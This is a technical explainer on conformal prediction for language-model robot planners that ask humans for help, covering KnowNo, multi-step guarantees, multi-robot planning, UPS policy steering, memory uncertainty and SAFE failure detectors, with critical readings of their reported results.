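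The planner may also fail to propose the right action. In that case the right answer is the fifth option, "an option not listed here". If the set includes this option, the person tells the robot what to do, and the task can still succeed. If the set contains only this option, the robot has no action to carry out, so it must ask in this case too.

### KnowNo on a simulated table

The help rates Ren and colleagues reported in 2023 come from an old model, PaLM-2L, but their comparison of rules for deciding when to ask for help is still useful.

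In the simulation, a robot arm moved coloured blocks and bowls around a table. The researchers separately tested three kinds of ambiguity in the instructions: attribute (vague names, such as "receptacle" for a bowl), numeric (vague numbers) and spatial (vague positions, such as "next to" when the user had a particular side in mind).

"Robots That Ask For Help" compares KnowNo with five other methods, using 200 trials for each method and each kind of ambiguity and a target success rate of 85%. Simple Set adds options until their letter scores reach a threshold, and Ensemble Set does the same with answer frequencies. Prompt Set has the language model list the plausible options itself. Binary uses the "Certain/Uncertain" prompt, and No Help never asks.

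KnowNo stayed closest to the target overall. Simple Set and Ensemble Set did not reach it consistently, and the other three methods, which have no setting for the error level, missed it by more. The gaps grew as the instructions became more ambiguous. With spatial ambiguity, Prompt Set completed only 35% of the tasks.

Coverage measured over 200 trials varies by chance. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques F., 2023) derives the distribution of measured coverage over a given number of new cases. It depends only on the error level, the size of the calibration set and the number of new cases, not on the model or the kind of data. With KnowNo's 400 calibration examples and an average coverage of 89%, the standard deviation over 200 trials is about 2.7 percentage points, so a system that works correctly could easily score between 84% and 94%.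 Small deviations from the target are therefore weak evidence for or against a method, though chance would not plausibly explain a score of 35%.

| Kind of ambiguity | Average set size | Share of tasks in which KnowNo asked |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 1.18 | 18% |
| Spatial | 2.23 | 69% |
| Numeric | 2.17 | 79% |

The researchers also varied the error level to compare how much help each method needed to reach the same success rate. KnowNo needed less than Simple Set, by as much as 24% at some success levels when the instructions were most ambiguous. The researchers tried to strengthen the two prompt-based methods by fine-tuning GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, on examples, but the model overfitted, learning the examples without getting better at new ones. The published comparison therefore uses only prompting for these two methods.

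### KnowNo in an office kitchen

The kitchen experiment used a mobile robot in front of a counter, with drawers, a microwave and three waste bins nearby. The researchers drew the instructions evenly from seven types. Some were clear, such as "Bring me a Coke", and some had several acceptable answers. Others required the robot to work out what "it" referred to or to avoid a danger, as with the metal bowl. For spatially ambiguous instructions, such as "Put the Coke in the drawer" when there were two drawers, the user was equally likely to mean either one.

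| Method and model | Target | Correct plan | Task completed | Average set size | Robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, PaLM-2L | 85% | 87% | 76% | 2.22 | 67% |
| Simple Set, PaLM-2L | 76% | 87% | 75% | 2.38 | 81% |
| No Help, PaLM-2L | none | 62% | 51% | – | 0% |
| KnowNo, instruction-tuned PaLM-2L | 85% | 86% | not tested | 1.86 | 67% |
| KnowNo, GPT-3.5 | 85% | 87% | not tested | 2.50 | 86% |

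The researchers chose Simple Set's target so that both methods would produce equally many correct plans. KnowNo then asked for help in 14 percentage points fewer scenarios. For example, in one scenario the user asked for a fruit, and either the apple or the orange on the counter would do. KnowNo's set held only the apple, so the robot could act without asking. Simple Set also included "an option not listed here" to bring its total up to the target, so the robot asked an unnecessary question.

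KnowNo met its target for correct plans, but it completed only 76% of the tasks, less than the 85% in the proposition. The main reason is that the robot carried out its chosen actions successfully only about 86% of the time, while the proposition assumes that it always does.

The help rate of 67% is also high for this mix of instructions. The researchers describe the user's goal as random in only one of the seven instruction types, the spatially ambiguous one. A better planner could have settled many of the other instructions from general knowledge or by choosing any acceptable object. Much of the asking probably reflects weak scores rather than questions only the user could answer.

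Ren and colleagues also tested a two-armed robot on instructions that were all ambiguous about which arm to use. With the target again at 85%, the plan was correct in 84% of scenarios and the robot asked for help in 92%. In ten trials, the physical robot succeeded nine times and asked for help nine times.

### The smallest sets do not mean the fewest questions

According to the second part of KnowNo's proposition, if the confidence scores are true probabilities, no other method with the same completion rate has a smaller average prediction set. Even with perfect scores, the smallest average set does not necessarily mean the fewest interruptions. Ren and colleagues' conclusion on their project page that human help is minimal therefore does not follow if help means how often the robot interrupts someone.

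Suppose half of a robot's instructions leave two options, with true probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30. The other half leave five options, with probabilities of 0.36, 0.34, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10. The target coverage is 85%. A single cutoff of 0.30 keeps two options for every instruction. Under another rule, the robot acts on the top option when there are two and shows the full list when there are five.

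| Rule | Set size, two-option instructions | Set size, five-option instructions | Average set size | Coverage | Robot asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cutoff of 0.30 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 85% | 100% |
| Ask only when there are five options | 1 | 5 | 3 | 85% | 50% |

The cutoff gives the smallest average set, but the robot asks twice as often. The better rule depends on whether a person minds a long list more than an interruption, and on how serious a mistake would be. With the second rule, the robot acts wrongly in 30% of the two-option scenarios, whereas with the cutoff it never acts without asking, and the person halts it after every miss.

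The published results also show that smaller sets do not always mean fewer requests for help. In the simulation, KnowNo's sets were slightly larger for spatial ambiguity than for numeric ambiguity, yet the robot asked for help less often. In the kitchen, the instruction-tuned model reduced the average set from 2.22 options to 1.86, mostly by shortening sets of three or four options, and the help rate did not change.

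Coverage can also be uneven even when sets are small on average. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that a single cutoff tends to cover easy cases more often than the target and hard cases less often. In the invented example, the cutoff covers all of the two-option instructions but only 70% of the five-option ones. Angelopoulos and Bates also say that the method with the smallest average set is not necessarily the best, and that a good method gives small sets for easy cases and large sets for hard ones.

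The assumption that the model's probabilities are true is also doubtful. Ren and colleagues argue that it may be a good approximation for language models, because training rewards a model for assigning accurate probabilities to the next token. But Simple Set did not consistently reach its target, which is evidence against their argument.

*Uncertainty aware LLM*, an undated review of more than 106 studies of conformal prediction with language models, reports that methods that do not use the model's internal token scores tend to give smaller prediction sets and coverage closer to the target. The studies used different models and tasks, so the review does not show that such a method would have outperformed KnowNo in the kitchen.

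## Guarantees for plans of several steps

Most household tasks require more than one decision, and the user cares whether all of them are right. Suppose a task has ten steps and each step's prediction set contains the right option 95% of the time. If misses at different steps are independent, the chance that all ten sets contain the right option is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

Without independence, the figure could be anywhere from 50%, if no task has more than one miss, to 95%, if all the misses fall in the same few tasks.

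Lin and colleagues prove that calibrated confidence has the same problem. In their example, an agent takes two steps whose success depends on a single toss of a fair coin. Each step succeeds half the time, so a constant confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated at both steps, and multiplying the two gives 0.25. But if both steps succeed on heads, the agent completes the task half the time. If the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails, it never does. For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both succeed is

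p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. Calibrating each step separately gives an engineer no information about ρ.

Lin and colleagues also tested two models in ALFWorld, a simulated household, and found that both were more likely to succeed at a step if they had succeeded at all the earlier ones. Multiplying the success rates of the steps therefore underestimated the success rate of plans longer than a few steps. Two models in one simulator are limited evidence, but the results suggest that mistakes tend to cluster in the same tasks.

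### Splitting the error level between the steps

Splitting 100 ten-step tasks into 1,000 separate decisions does not give a valid calibration set, because the decisions are not exchangeable. Each action changes what the robot sees next. If it picks up the metal bowl, for example, the next scene has that bowl in the gripper. Steps of one task also share an instruction and a room. Even if the decisions were exchangeable, the guarantee would cover only one step at a time.

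The simplest fix is the union bound. The chance of at least one miss is at most the sum of the chances of a miss at each step, however the steps depend on each other. For a task of T steps with a total error level of ε, the engineer allows each step an error level of ε/T and calibrates a separate threshold for each step. The first threshold uses the first steps of the calibration tasks, the second uses the second steps, and so on. With ten steps and a target of 85% for the whole task, each step gets an error level of 1.5%. That requires at least 66 calibration tasks, compared with six for a single decision at 85%.

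Earlier robotics work used this bound, and Ren and colleagues describe that work as too conservative. How conservative the bound is depends on how the misses are distributed across tasks. If the misses are independent, 14.0% of tasks will contain at least one, which is close to the 15% that the user accepts. If they all occur in the same tasks, only 1.5% of tasks will contain any, and the robot will ask far more often than the target requires.

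### One score for the whole task

KnowNo treats a whole task as a single data point. A person works through each calibration task and marks the right option at every step. The task's nonconformity score is 1 minus the model's lowest confidence in the right option across all steps. The engineer finds the threshold q from these scores in the usual way. The tasks are exchangeable even though the steps are not, so the earlier proof applies to the tasks' scores.

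Here are seven invented calibration tasks of three steps each, with the model's confidence in the right option.

| Task | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Lowest | Nonconformity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| D | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| E | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
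| F | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| G | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.78 |

With ε = 0.25, the threshold is the score in position ⌈8 × 0.75⌉ = 6, which is 0.67. At each step, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.33.

If the engineer pooled the 21 steps instead, the cutoff would be 0.58. The prediction sets would then include the right option in 17 of the 21 steps, but only three of the seven tasks would have it in all three steps. The union bound would set the error level for each step at 8.3%. Seven tasks are too few to support that level, so every set would contain every option and the robot would ask at every step.

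In principle, the threshold defines a set of whole plans, namely those whose lowest confidence is at least 1 − q. The robot can't list this set in advance, because it sees the third scene only after it has finished the second step. It builds an ordinary prediction set at each step instead, and Ren and colleagues prove that the result is the same:

- A plan belongs to the whole-plan set exactly when its lowest confidence is at least 1 − q.
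- The lowest of several numbers is at least 1 − q exactly when each of them is.
- Each action's confidence is at least 1 − q exactly when the action belongs to the prediction set for its step.

The whole-plan set therefore contains every plan that can be made by taking one action from each step's set. If it contains the right plan in 75% of tasks, then every step's set contains the right action in the same 75%.

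Suppose the robot now hears "heat the bowl, then put the sponge in the drawer".

| Step | Leading options | Options at or above 0.33 | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pick up plastic bowl 0.48, pick up metal bowl 0.37 | Both | Asks, and the user answers "plastic" |
| 2 | Put bowl in microwave 0.81, put bowl in bin 0.09 | Microwave | Acts |
| 3 | Put sponge in top drawer 0.52, in bottom drawer 0.30 | Top drawer | Acts |

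The whole-plan set contains 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 plans. If the user meant the bottom drawer, the robot gets the third step wrong without asking, and the task counts toward the 25% of tasks that may fail at this error level.

Ren and colleagues' claim that KnowNo produces the smallest possible sets also holds for plans of several steps, again provided that the model's scores are true probabilities. But the claim is now about the number of plans in the set, which reflects the number of questions even less closely than the size of a single-step set does. For example, step sets of sizes 2, 2 and 1 make four plans and lead to two questions, while sizes 4, 1 and 1 also make four plans but lead to only one question.

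Scoring a task by its worst step improves little on the union bound when misses are independent. To reach 85% coverage overall, each of ten steps would need 98.4%, compared with 98.5% under the union bound. The method helps more when misses cluster, as they seem to in ALFWorld, and the engineer doesn't have to know in advance how much they cluster. Whether or not they do, longer tasks have lower worst scores, so the cutoff falls and the robot asks more often. Longer tasks also take more time to label. Ren and colleagues needed about four hours for 400 tasks of several steps.

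### If an earlier step went wrong

The calibration tasks come from runs in which every earlier action was right, so a wrong action can lead the robot into scenes that no calibration task contains. The bound on completed tasks still holds because the run resembles a calibration run until the first miss, after which the task already counts as a failure. But the prediction sets after a miss have no guaranteed coverage, so the robot can't rely on them to notice or repair the mistake. A dropped bowl or a wrong answer from the user can also make the run differ from the calibration runs, even when every set so far has contained the right option. Such failures are in addition to the failure rate ε.

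Someone also has to decide what counts as right at a single step. For example, a robot might put a heavy pot where the plan said but block the drawer it has to open next. Lin and colleagues distinguish two rules for labeling such a step. The first counts it as right if it achieved its own goal, and the second only if the task can still be completed. Under the second rule, a task succeeds exactly when all its steps are right, but the labeler has to foresee the rest of the task.

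### Steps with several acceptable actions

If a user would be happy with either a Coke or a Sprite, KnowNo again guarantees that the set contains at least one acceptable option.

Over several steps, the acceptable choices form a tree. A robot that has to pick up three blocks may start with the blue or the green one, and what is acceptable next depends on that choice. The calibration procedure follows one branch, taking the acceptable option with the highest confidence at each step. The proof requires the person to stay on that branch by choosing the first acceptable option from the robot's list, which is ordered by confidence. A user who would accept either a Coke or a Sprite takes the robot off the calibrated branch by choosing the Sprite when the Coke is higher on the list.

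For the model that judges their robot's possible movements, Yuan and colleagues also score a task by its worst step, with two or three judgements per task. But at each step they use the acceptable option with the lowest confidence rather than the highest, so the guarantee is that the set contains all the acceptable options.

Suppose the model gives the Coke 0.50 and the Sprite 0.25. Under the first rule, this step adds a nonconformity score of 0.50 to the calibration, and with a cutoff of 0.33 the robot fetches the Coke without asking. Under the second rule, the score is 0.75, and the set is meant to contain both drinks. Whenever it does, the robot has at least two options and asks. The higher scores also lower the cutoff for every other step, so the robot asks more often even at steps with only one acceptable action.

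The extra questions make sense given how Yuan and colleagues label their data. For an instruction such as "move the cup to a bin", they mark both bins as correct, because the words fit both and the user hasn't specified one. They want the robot to ask about all plausible choices instead of guessing. Ren and colleagues count an option as correct only if it meets the user's actual goal, however vague the instruction. Requiring the set to contain all the correct options is sensible if "correct" means "consistent with the words", but if it means "fine with the user", the robot asks questions whose answers don't matter.

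### KnowNo sorts toy food

Ren and colleagues tested the multi-step method in 2023 with a robot arm that sorted toy food. Each trial started with three items on the table. The simulated user liked healthy food such as eggs and fruit and disliked doughnuts and sweets, but the prompt included only some of these preferences. The researchers ran 50 trials with KnowNo at a target of 75% and 50 with Simple Set at a target of 58%, chosen because it gave the same rate of correct plans as KnowNo in simulation.

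| Method | Target | Correct plan | Task completed | Average set size | Steps with a question | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 1.72 | 58% | 92% |
| Simple Set | 58% | 76% | 72% | 2.04 | 72% | 100% |
| No Help | none | 41% | 38% | – | 0% | 0% |

Ren and colleagues write that KnowNo met the target precisely. Fifty trials are too few to confirm this, because a result of 76% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from the low 60s to the mid-80s. The comparison with No Help is more convincing, since the questions raised the share of correct plans by 35 percentage points.

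KnowNo asked for help in 14 percentage points fewer steps than Simple Set, but in only 8 points fewer trials. KnowNo asked in 58% of steps, and if its questions were independent across steps, it would ask at least once in 93% of three-step tasks, close to the 92% in the table. The rate per trial matters more to someone who hopes to leave the room while the robot works, and by that measure KnowNo needed help only slightly less often than Simple Set. When the researchers set Simple Set's target to 75% as well, it asked in 87% of steps.

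### Routes of different lengths

A robot that follows directions through a building makes a different number of decisions on each route and has a different number of options at each decision. *ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) adapts the worst-step score to this case. It uses navigation policies, which are models that take an instruction and a panoramic view and assign a probability to each neighbouring viewpoint and to stopping. Each route contributes one score, however long it is, so the engineer doesn't have to divide the error level among a fixed number of steps.

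They also adjust the score to the policy's confidence. In the simplest version, the score for an action with probability p is

(1 − p) ÷ (2 − p_max)

where p_max is the probability of the policy's favourite action at that step. Take a threshold of 0.6. When the favourite has a probability of 0.9, another action needs at least 0.34 to enter the set, so only the favourite does. When the favourite has just 0.4, a probability of 0.04 is enough. The sets therefore grow at the steps where the policy has no clear preference.

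If the calibration routes and the new routes are exchangeable, the sets contain the right action at every step for the chosen share of routes. Feliren and colleagues checked this with 300 random splits of the same pool of routes, and the average coverage of whole routes was within 0.2 percentage points of the target. In buildings absent from the policy's training data, coverage fell below the target in five of the six combinations of policy and dataset.

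They also compared their method with calibration on pooled steps. The table below shows the results for DUET, one of the four policies, in the new buildings. Each cell gives the average share of a route's steps for which the set contained the right action, then the average number of actions in the set.

| Error level | Pooled steps | One score per route |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.4% / 2.6 | 96.5% / 6.7 |
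| 20% | 72.9% / 1.4 | 93.6% / 6.1 |
| 30% | 60.8% / 1.0 | 89.7% / 5.2 |

Pooling missed its target at all three levels. At the 30% level, its sets contained little besides the policy's top-ranked action, so the robot would hardly ever have asked for help, even though the right action was missing at nearly two steps in five. Some of this shortfall probably comes from the change of buildings rather than pooling. The route scores exceed the single-step target because the method is designed for the harder goal of covering every step. The drawback is larger sets, with five to seven actions at a typical step.

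With sets that large, a robot that asks whenever a set holds more than one action will ask most of the time. Feliren and colleagues simulated this with a helper who always knew the right way. Without help, DUET reached its goal on 71.2% of routes. When it asked about every set with more than one action, it succeeded on 98.8% of routes, with an ask rate of 68.7%, which appears to be the share of steps at which it asked. When it asked only about sets of more than eight actions, it succeeded on 91.1%, with an ask rate of 32.3%.

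The coverage guarantee doesn't extend to these success rates. A robot that acts alone on a set of eight actions takes the one it ranks highest, and coverage ensures only that the right action is among the eight. Human help also changes the robot's route. KnowNo's calibration runs contain only right actions, so a correct answer keeps the robot in situations like those in the runs. The researchers recorded the navigation policies acting alone, so each correction leads to situations that the recorded routes may not represent.

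### Several robots

For a team, the sequence includes each robot's decision at each step. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) presents S-ATLAS, a planner in which robots take turns choosing actions. Each robot's language model receives the mission and all the decisions so far, then scores every action available to that robot. A mission with three robots and six time steps becomes a sequence of 18 decisions. The engineer scores the sequence by the worst of the 18 decisions and applies one cutoff to all of them. The proof is the same as for a single robot. Because each robot has its own prediction set, the user can see which robot needs help.

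Planning for the whole team at once is much harder. With 28 actions per robot, two robots have 784 joint actions, and 15 robots have about 5 × 10²¹. Asking GPT-3.5 to propose four joint actions, as KnowNo does for one robot, worked badly for teams. At least one proposal was valid in 95% of planning steps for one robot, 48% for three and 20% for ten. Current models may well do better.

Wang and colleagues tested S-ATLAS on 110 simulated household missions with one to 15 robots. With GPT-3.5, the plan was correct in 94.6% of missions when the target was 90%, and in 96.6% when it was 95%. The robots asked for help with 4.4% of decisions at the lower target and 8.1% at the higher one. With Llama 2-7b, a weaker model, they asked for help with 25% and 40%.

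These rates look far lower than KnowNo's, but they are per decision. If questions arose independently, a rate of 4.4% would mean at least one question in more than half of 18-decision missions. The tasks also differ, since these missions have no equivalent of the hidden food preferences in KnowNo's experiment.

The researchers also compared S-ATLAS with a planner that scores all 784 joint actions of two robots. With Llama 3-8b and a target of 90%, the help rate was 8% for S-ATLAS and 30% for the joint planner. One question from the joint planner covers both robots, so the two rates may not be directly comparable. Doubling the S-ATLAS rate to allow for this gives 16%, still well below 30%.

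When a robot's set holds more than one action, S-ATLAS can also try to avoid asking a person by having the robots choose again in a different order. In one mission, the first robot's set held both going to a water bottle and going to the closed fridge that contained it. When the second robot chose first, its set held only the fridge. Reordering avoided a question in two of the five missions where the researchers tried it.

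Wang and colleagues argue that this reordering preserves the guarantee, because the calibration sequences can also use random orders. But the robots keep an order because it produced sets with a single action, so that order is no longer random, and the model may be confidently wrong in it. The researchers switched reordering off when they measured the success rates, so those results don't show whether the guarantee holds with reordering.

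## When the robot misperceives the scene or cannot carry out the action

The coverage guarantee limits how often the prediction set omits the sentence that describes the right action. It does not guarantee that the robot will complete that action. The robot can complete it only if the scene description is true, the right action is among the candidate options or covered by "an option not listed here", and the controller is able to carry it out.

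A false scene description can lead to a mistake without any sign of doubt. Suppose the object detector labels an enamelled steel bowl "plastic bowl". The planner picks "put plastic bowl in microwave" with high confidence, which would be reasonable if the label were correct. The prediction set contains only that option, so the robot heats a metal bowl without asking.

Engineers could bring some of these errors into the calibration by running the real detector on every calibration scenario and marking the right option by looking at the real scene. Detector errors would then often give the right option a low score, and calibration would lower the cutoff to allow for them. Ren and colleagues leave this to future work, along with uncertainty about the controller. They say KnowNo's main limitation is that it assumes a complete text description and successful execution.

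### What execution cost in the kitchen

In KnowNo's kitchen test, the plan was correct in 87% of scenarios, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. In about 11% of scenarios, the robot failed even though the plan was correct. The error level the user sets limits only how often the plan is wrong.

A stricter error level for planning could in principle compensate for a controller that sometimes fails. When its plan was correct, the kitchen robot completed the task in about 87.4% of cases (0.76 ÷ 0.87). If the execution failures are independent of planning, completing 85% of all tasks requires a correct plan in about 97% of scenarios (0.85 ÷ 0.874). With 400 calibration scenarios and a guarantee that holds for 99% of calibration sets, the threshold would have to move from the 44th worst calibration score to about the fourth worst. The robot would ask for help far more often, but none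 of its questions would address the execution failures. If the controller carries out fewer than 85% of correct plans, the robot cannot reach the target however often it asks.

The gap varies with the robot and the objects. For the arm that sorted toy food, it was only two percentage points.

### Options that describe what the robot would do

KnowNo gets its options from a language model that has no information about how well the controller works. Uncertainty-aware policy steering (UPS), a method by Yuan and colleagues, gets them from the controller instead. It works with any policy that produces varied movements when run several times on the same scene. UPS goes through five steps at each phase of a task, such as grasping or placing.

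1. The policy proposes ten movements. It generates only a short burst at a time, and from one burst it is often impossible to tell where the movement is heading.
2. A world model, a network trained to predict what the cameras will show after a movement, predicts the result of each burst. The program feeds the last predicted image back to the policy, which generates the next burst, until each movement covers the whole phase.
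3. A vision-language model describes each predicted outcome in a sentence, such as "The robot inserts the block into the back right hole." The program merges sentences with the same meaning and adds "none of the above".
4. Another vision-language model scores the options against the user's instruction, and a conformal cutoff turns the scores into a prediction set.
5. If the set holds a single movement, the robot executes it. If it holds more than one option, the robot asks a question, rewrites the instruction to include the answer and scores the options again. If it holds only "none of the above", a person corrects the movement with a hand controller.

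A skill the robot lacks should therefore never appear on the list. If the gripper always misses the left hole, none of the ten sentences will describe a block in the left hole, and a user who wants the block there should get "none of the above".

### Splitting confidence by what the user might mean

The fourth step failed when the researchers simply asked the model to score the options. For example, if the instruction is "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole" and all ten movements end in the right hole, the model strongly favours "right hole" and does not account for the possibility that the user is left-handed.

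Yuan and colleagues therefore split the question. The model first lists what the user might mean, then estimates how likely each intent is, and finally scores the options separately for each intent. The confidence in an option is the weighted sum:

P(option | instruction) = Σ P(option | intent) × P(intent | instruction)

Here is the sum for the block, with invented numbers.

| Intent | Probability of the intent | "Right hole" if this is the intent | "None of the above" if this is the intent |
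|---|---|---|---|
| The user wants the right hole | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| The user wants the left hole | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.68 | 0.32 |

With a cutoff of 0.30, both options enter the set and the robot asks the user. If the user answers "left", the rewritten instruction leaves only the second intent. The score of "none of the above" then rises to 0.95, and the robot asks for a physical correction. If the user answers "right", the robot inserts the block.

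The result depends heavily on the estimated probabilities of the intents. About one person in ten is left-handed. If the model used that figure, "none of the above" would score 0.14, below the cutoff, so the robot would use the right hole without asking. The factoring makes the model include the possibility of a left-handed user, but it may not give that possibility enough probability to trigger a question.

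### Tests with cups, blocks and nuts

Yuan and colleagues tested UPS on three tasks. A simulated arm placed a square nut on a peg, and a real arm put a cup into one of two bins and a block into one of two holes. For each task, they set a target of 85% and used 80 calibration scenarios and 40 test scenarios, half with clear instructions and half with ambiguous ones.

They tested every combination of three ways of scoring the options and three ways of building the set. The model either reported its confidence directly, reasoned step by step before reporting it, or used the split by intent. The program built each set with either the conformal cutoff or one of two rules that add up scores until they pass a total. Combining the split by intent with the conformal cutoff gave the best balance, with coverage of at least 85% and comparatively few unnecessary questions. When the model reasoned step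 by step, it tended to find ambiguity everywhere, and with some of the set-building rules the robot asked nearly every time.

The researchers also replaced the model's self-reported numbers with the probabilities of the option letters, which KnowNo also uses. The letter probabilities did worse because they often favoured one valid option so strongly that the other valid option dropped out of the set. On the simulated task, no method that used them reached the target without asking too often. Lin and colleagues, however, found that stated confidence did poorly in household agents, though their agents were forecasting the success of a whole task. The best source of scores seems to depend on the model and the question.

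The coverage results are weaker evidence than they look. For the real robot, the researchers drew the test instructions from the same list as the calibration instructions, so the test provides little information about new wordings. There were also few cases where the policy could not do what the user asked. Among the 20 clear test instructions for the real robot, the policy failed one while grasping and five while placing, so any coverage figure for such cases is based on about six scenarios.

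The results of the cup task show more directly what calibration changed. Forewarn, an earlier steering system, uses the same kind of predicted outcomes but simply follows the model's choice. The counts below are calculated from the shares the researchers report for 20 clear and 20 ambiguous instructions.

| System | Right action | Justified call for help | Wrong action | Needless call for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
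| Forewarn | 26 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| UPS with questions | 30 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| UPS after training on corrections | 34 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The policy alone succeeded in 14 of the 40 trials, compared with 34 for the retrained system. Choosing among predicted outcomes and asking for help accounted for 16 of the 20 additional successes, and the other four came with the training. After the training, the robot no longer called for help, and wrong actions rose from three to six. The numbers are too small to rule out chance, but they give a user who cares most about avoiding wrong actions no reason to prefer the retrained robot. If a justified call for help counts as a success, as it does in the researchers' reading of their theorem, the system scored 36 out of 40 before the training and 34 after.

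### How much physical help the robot needed

UPS is designed to replace physical corrections with questions when a question is enough. The researchers compared it with two established ways of collecting corrections. In HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and decides when to take over. In EnsembleDAgger, the robot requests a takeover when several versions of its policy disagree about the next movement. The table gives the average share of time steps in which a person intervened.

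| Task | UPS | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Block | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Nut (simulated) | 0.058 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

These figures give the share of time steps with an intervention, not the share of tasks in which the robot asked for help, so a robot could ask in every task and still have a low figure. The measure favours UPS by counting a question as a single time step, about the same as a moment of steering the arm, but it also favours HG-DAgger by leaving out the attention of the person who watches the robot. On the block task, UPS and HG-DAgger differ by one percentage point. EnsembleDAgger did much worse on all three tasks, probably because disagreement between movements is an unreliable sign of failure.

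The coverage theorem for UPS assumes that the sentences accurately describe what each movement would do. This requires the world model to predict the outcome correctly and the vision-language model to describe that prediction correctly. If the world model shows the block sliding into the hole when it would jam on the rim, the prediction set can contain the "right" sentence and the robot will still fail. UPS therefore replaces KnowNo's assumption that the controller always succeeds with the assumption that the system can predict when the controller will fail.

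That may be easier to satisfy, but it isn't guaranteed. On the nut task, UPS chose a successful action in 70% of clear scenarios and 65% of ambiguous ones, even after training on corrections. Yuan and colleagues attribute the lower results on the nut and block tasks to the difficulty of predicting precise contact between objects. They suggest that later work include uncertainty in the world model and the descriptions.

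### Looking again instead of asking

A robot that is unsure about the scene can use more of what its camera has recorded instead of asking a person. *Remember with Confidence* (Zhang, Gorlo and Carlone, 2026) presents UQ-DAAAM, an MIT memory system that does this for a robot travelling through a large outdoor area. The robot stores each object on a map with a written description, and a language model later answers questions from the map. Earlier memory systems treated the descriptions as true, although a vision-language model may describe the same object differently from different angles.

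UQ-DAAAM obtains three descriptions of each object from three recorded views. It converts each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar descriptions point in similar directions. It then lengthens a vector when the model gave low probabilities to the words it produced. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix Z, the uncertainty score is

u = log det(ZᵀZ + λI)

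where λ is a tiny constant that keeps the calculation stable. The determinant is large when the descriptions point in different directions and close to zero when they agree. For two vectors of length 1 with a similarity of 0.95, it is about 0.10. With a similarity of 0.5, it is 0.75.

If the score is above a threshold, the system selects up to two more recorded views in which the object is large and near the centre of the image, and has the model describe those too. A language model then merges all the descriptions, giving priority to the later views and keeping unresolved alternatives, such as "white or gray".

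In one case, the first descriptions of an object included an air vent and a shop sign, but closer views showed that it was a window with a dark frame. Another object was an animal sculpture, and the merged description left open whether it depicted a horse or a giraffe.

The researchers tested the system on recordings up to 36 minutes and 1.6 kilometres long. It answered 76.1% of descriptive questions correctly, compared with 71.1% for the original memory system. Accuracy was 71.6% when the extra views were of random objects and 73.8% when they were of objects with poor initial views. The average error in locating objects fell from 41.8 to 37.8 metres, but on the longest recordings it rose from 53.5 to 58.9 metres.

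Zhang and colleagues also report that the extra views brought 92.3% of the uncertain objects below the threshold. This figure is less convincing than the accuracy of the answers, because part of the fall is built into the formula. If two descriptions have a similarity of 0.5, adding a third with the same similarity to both lowers the determinant from 0.75 to 0.50, although the descriptions agree no better than before.

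The paper's "probabilistic guarantee" is also much weaker than a coverage guarantee. Zhang and colleagues assume that clearer views tend to produce descriptions that fit the existing ones better, and from this they prove that a clearer view is at least as likely as a less clear one to reduce the uncertainty score. The theorem does not limit how often a stored description is wrong.

Descriptions from different views can agree and still be wrong. The researchers describe a case where the model mistook a bicycle rack for a phone booth even in the clearer view, while its uncertainty score fell slightly. An enamelled steel bowl might look like plastic from every side. A second look requires nothing from the user, so it makes sense for the robot to try one before asking about the scene, but it can't show which of two correctly described bowls the user wants. The tests involved only recordings and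 questions, so they don't show whether the better descriptions would lead a robot to act more safely.

### Alarms during the movement

Some failures become visible only once the robot is moving. A policy may miss its grasp and carry on to the placing step with an empty gripper. For policies that output movements directly, researchers have built failure detectors that monitor the run and raise an alarm, so the robot can stop, back up or hand over to a person. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) motivates this work by noting that vision-language-action policies succeed in as many as 80 to 90% of familiar tasks, but only 30 to 60% of new ones.

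SAFE reads the policy's internal activations at each step and passes them through a small network that outputs a failure score. The network learns from recorded runs labeled only as successes or failures. The added computation takes less than a millisecond.

Conformal prediction, applied to whole curves of scores, sets the alarm threshold. The engineer averages the failure scores of successful calibration runs at each moment, then adds a margin wide enough that a new successful run stays below the threshold from start to finish with probability 1 − α. As with KnowNo's whole-task score, one calibrated limit covers every step. SAFE takes this threshold from FAIL-Detect, an earlier comparison of detectors by Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) that focused on single-task policies.

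The guarantee therefore limits false alarms but not missed failures. Suppose α = 10% and a robot succeeds at 60 tasks and fails at 40. On average, at most six of the successful runs will set off an alarm. The guarantee would hold whether the detector caught 35 of the failures or only five. It would hold even for a detector that raised an alarm at random in one run out of ten.

Lowering α makes the detector raise fewer alarms, so it misses more failures. A user who chooses 1% instead of 10% because they believe smaller is safer gets less protection. KnowNo's error level, ε, works in the opposite direction, since lowering it makes the robot ask more often and miss the right option less often.

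An engineer also can't tell from α alone how far to trust an alarm. Gu and colleagues write that a score above the threshold signals a failure "with nominal confidence 1 − α". But if only five runs in 100 fail and α is 10%, there may be nine or ten false alarms and at most five real ones. To limit missed failures, the engineer could calibrate on failed runs instead, but would then need a set of failures that resemble future ones.

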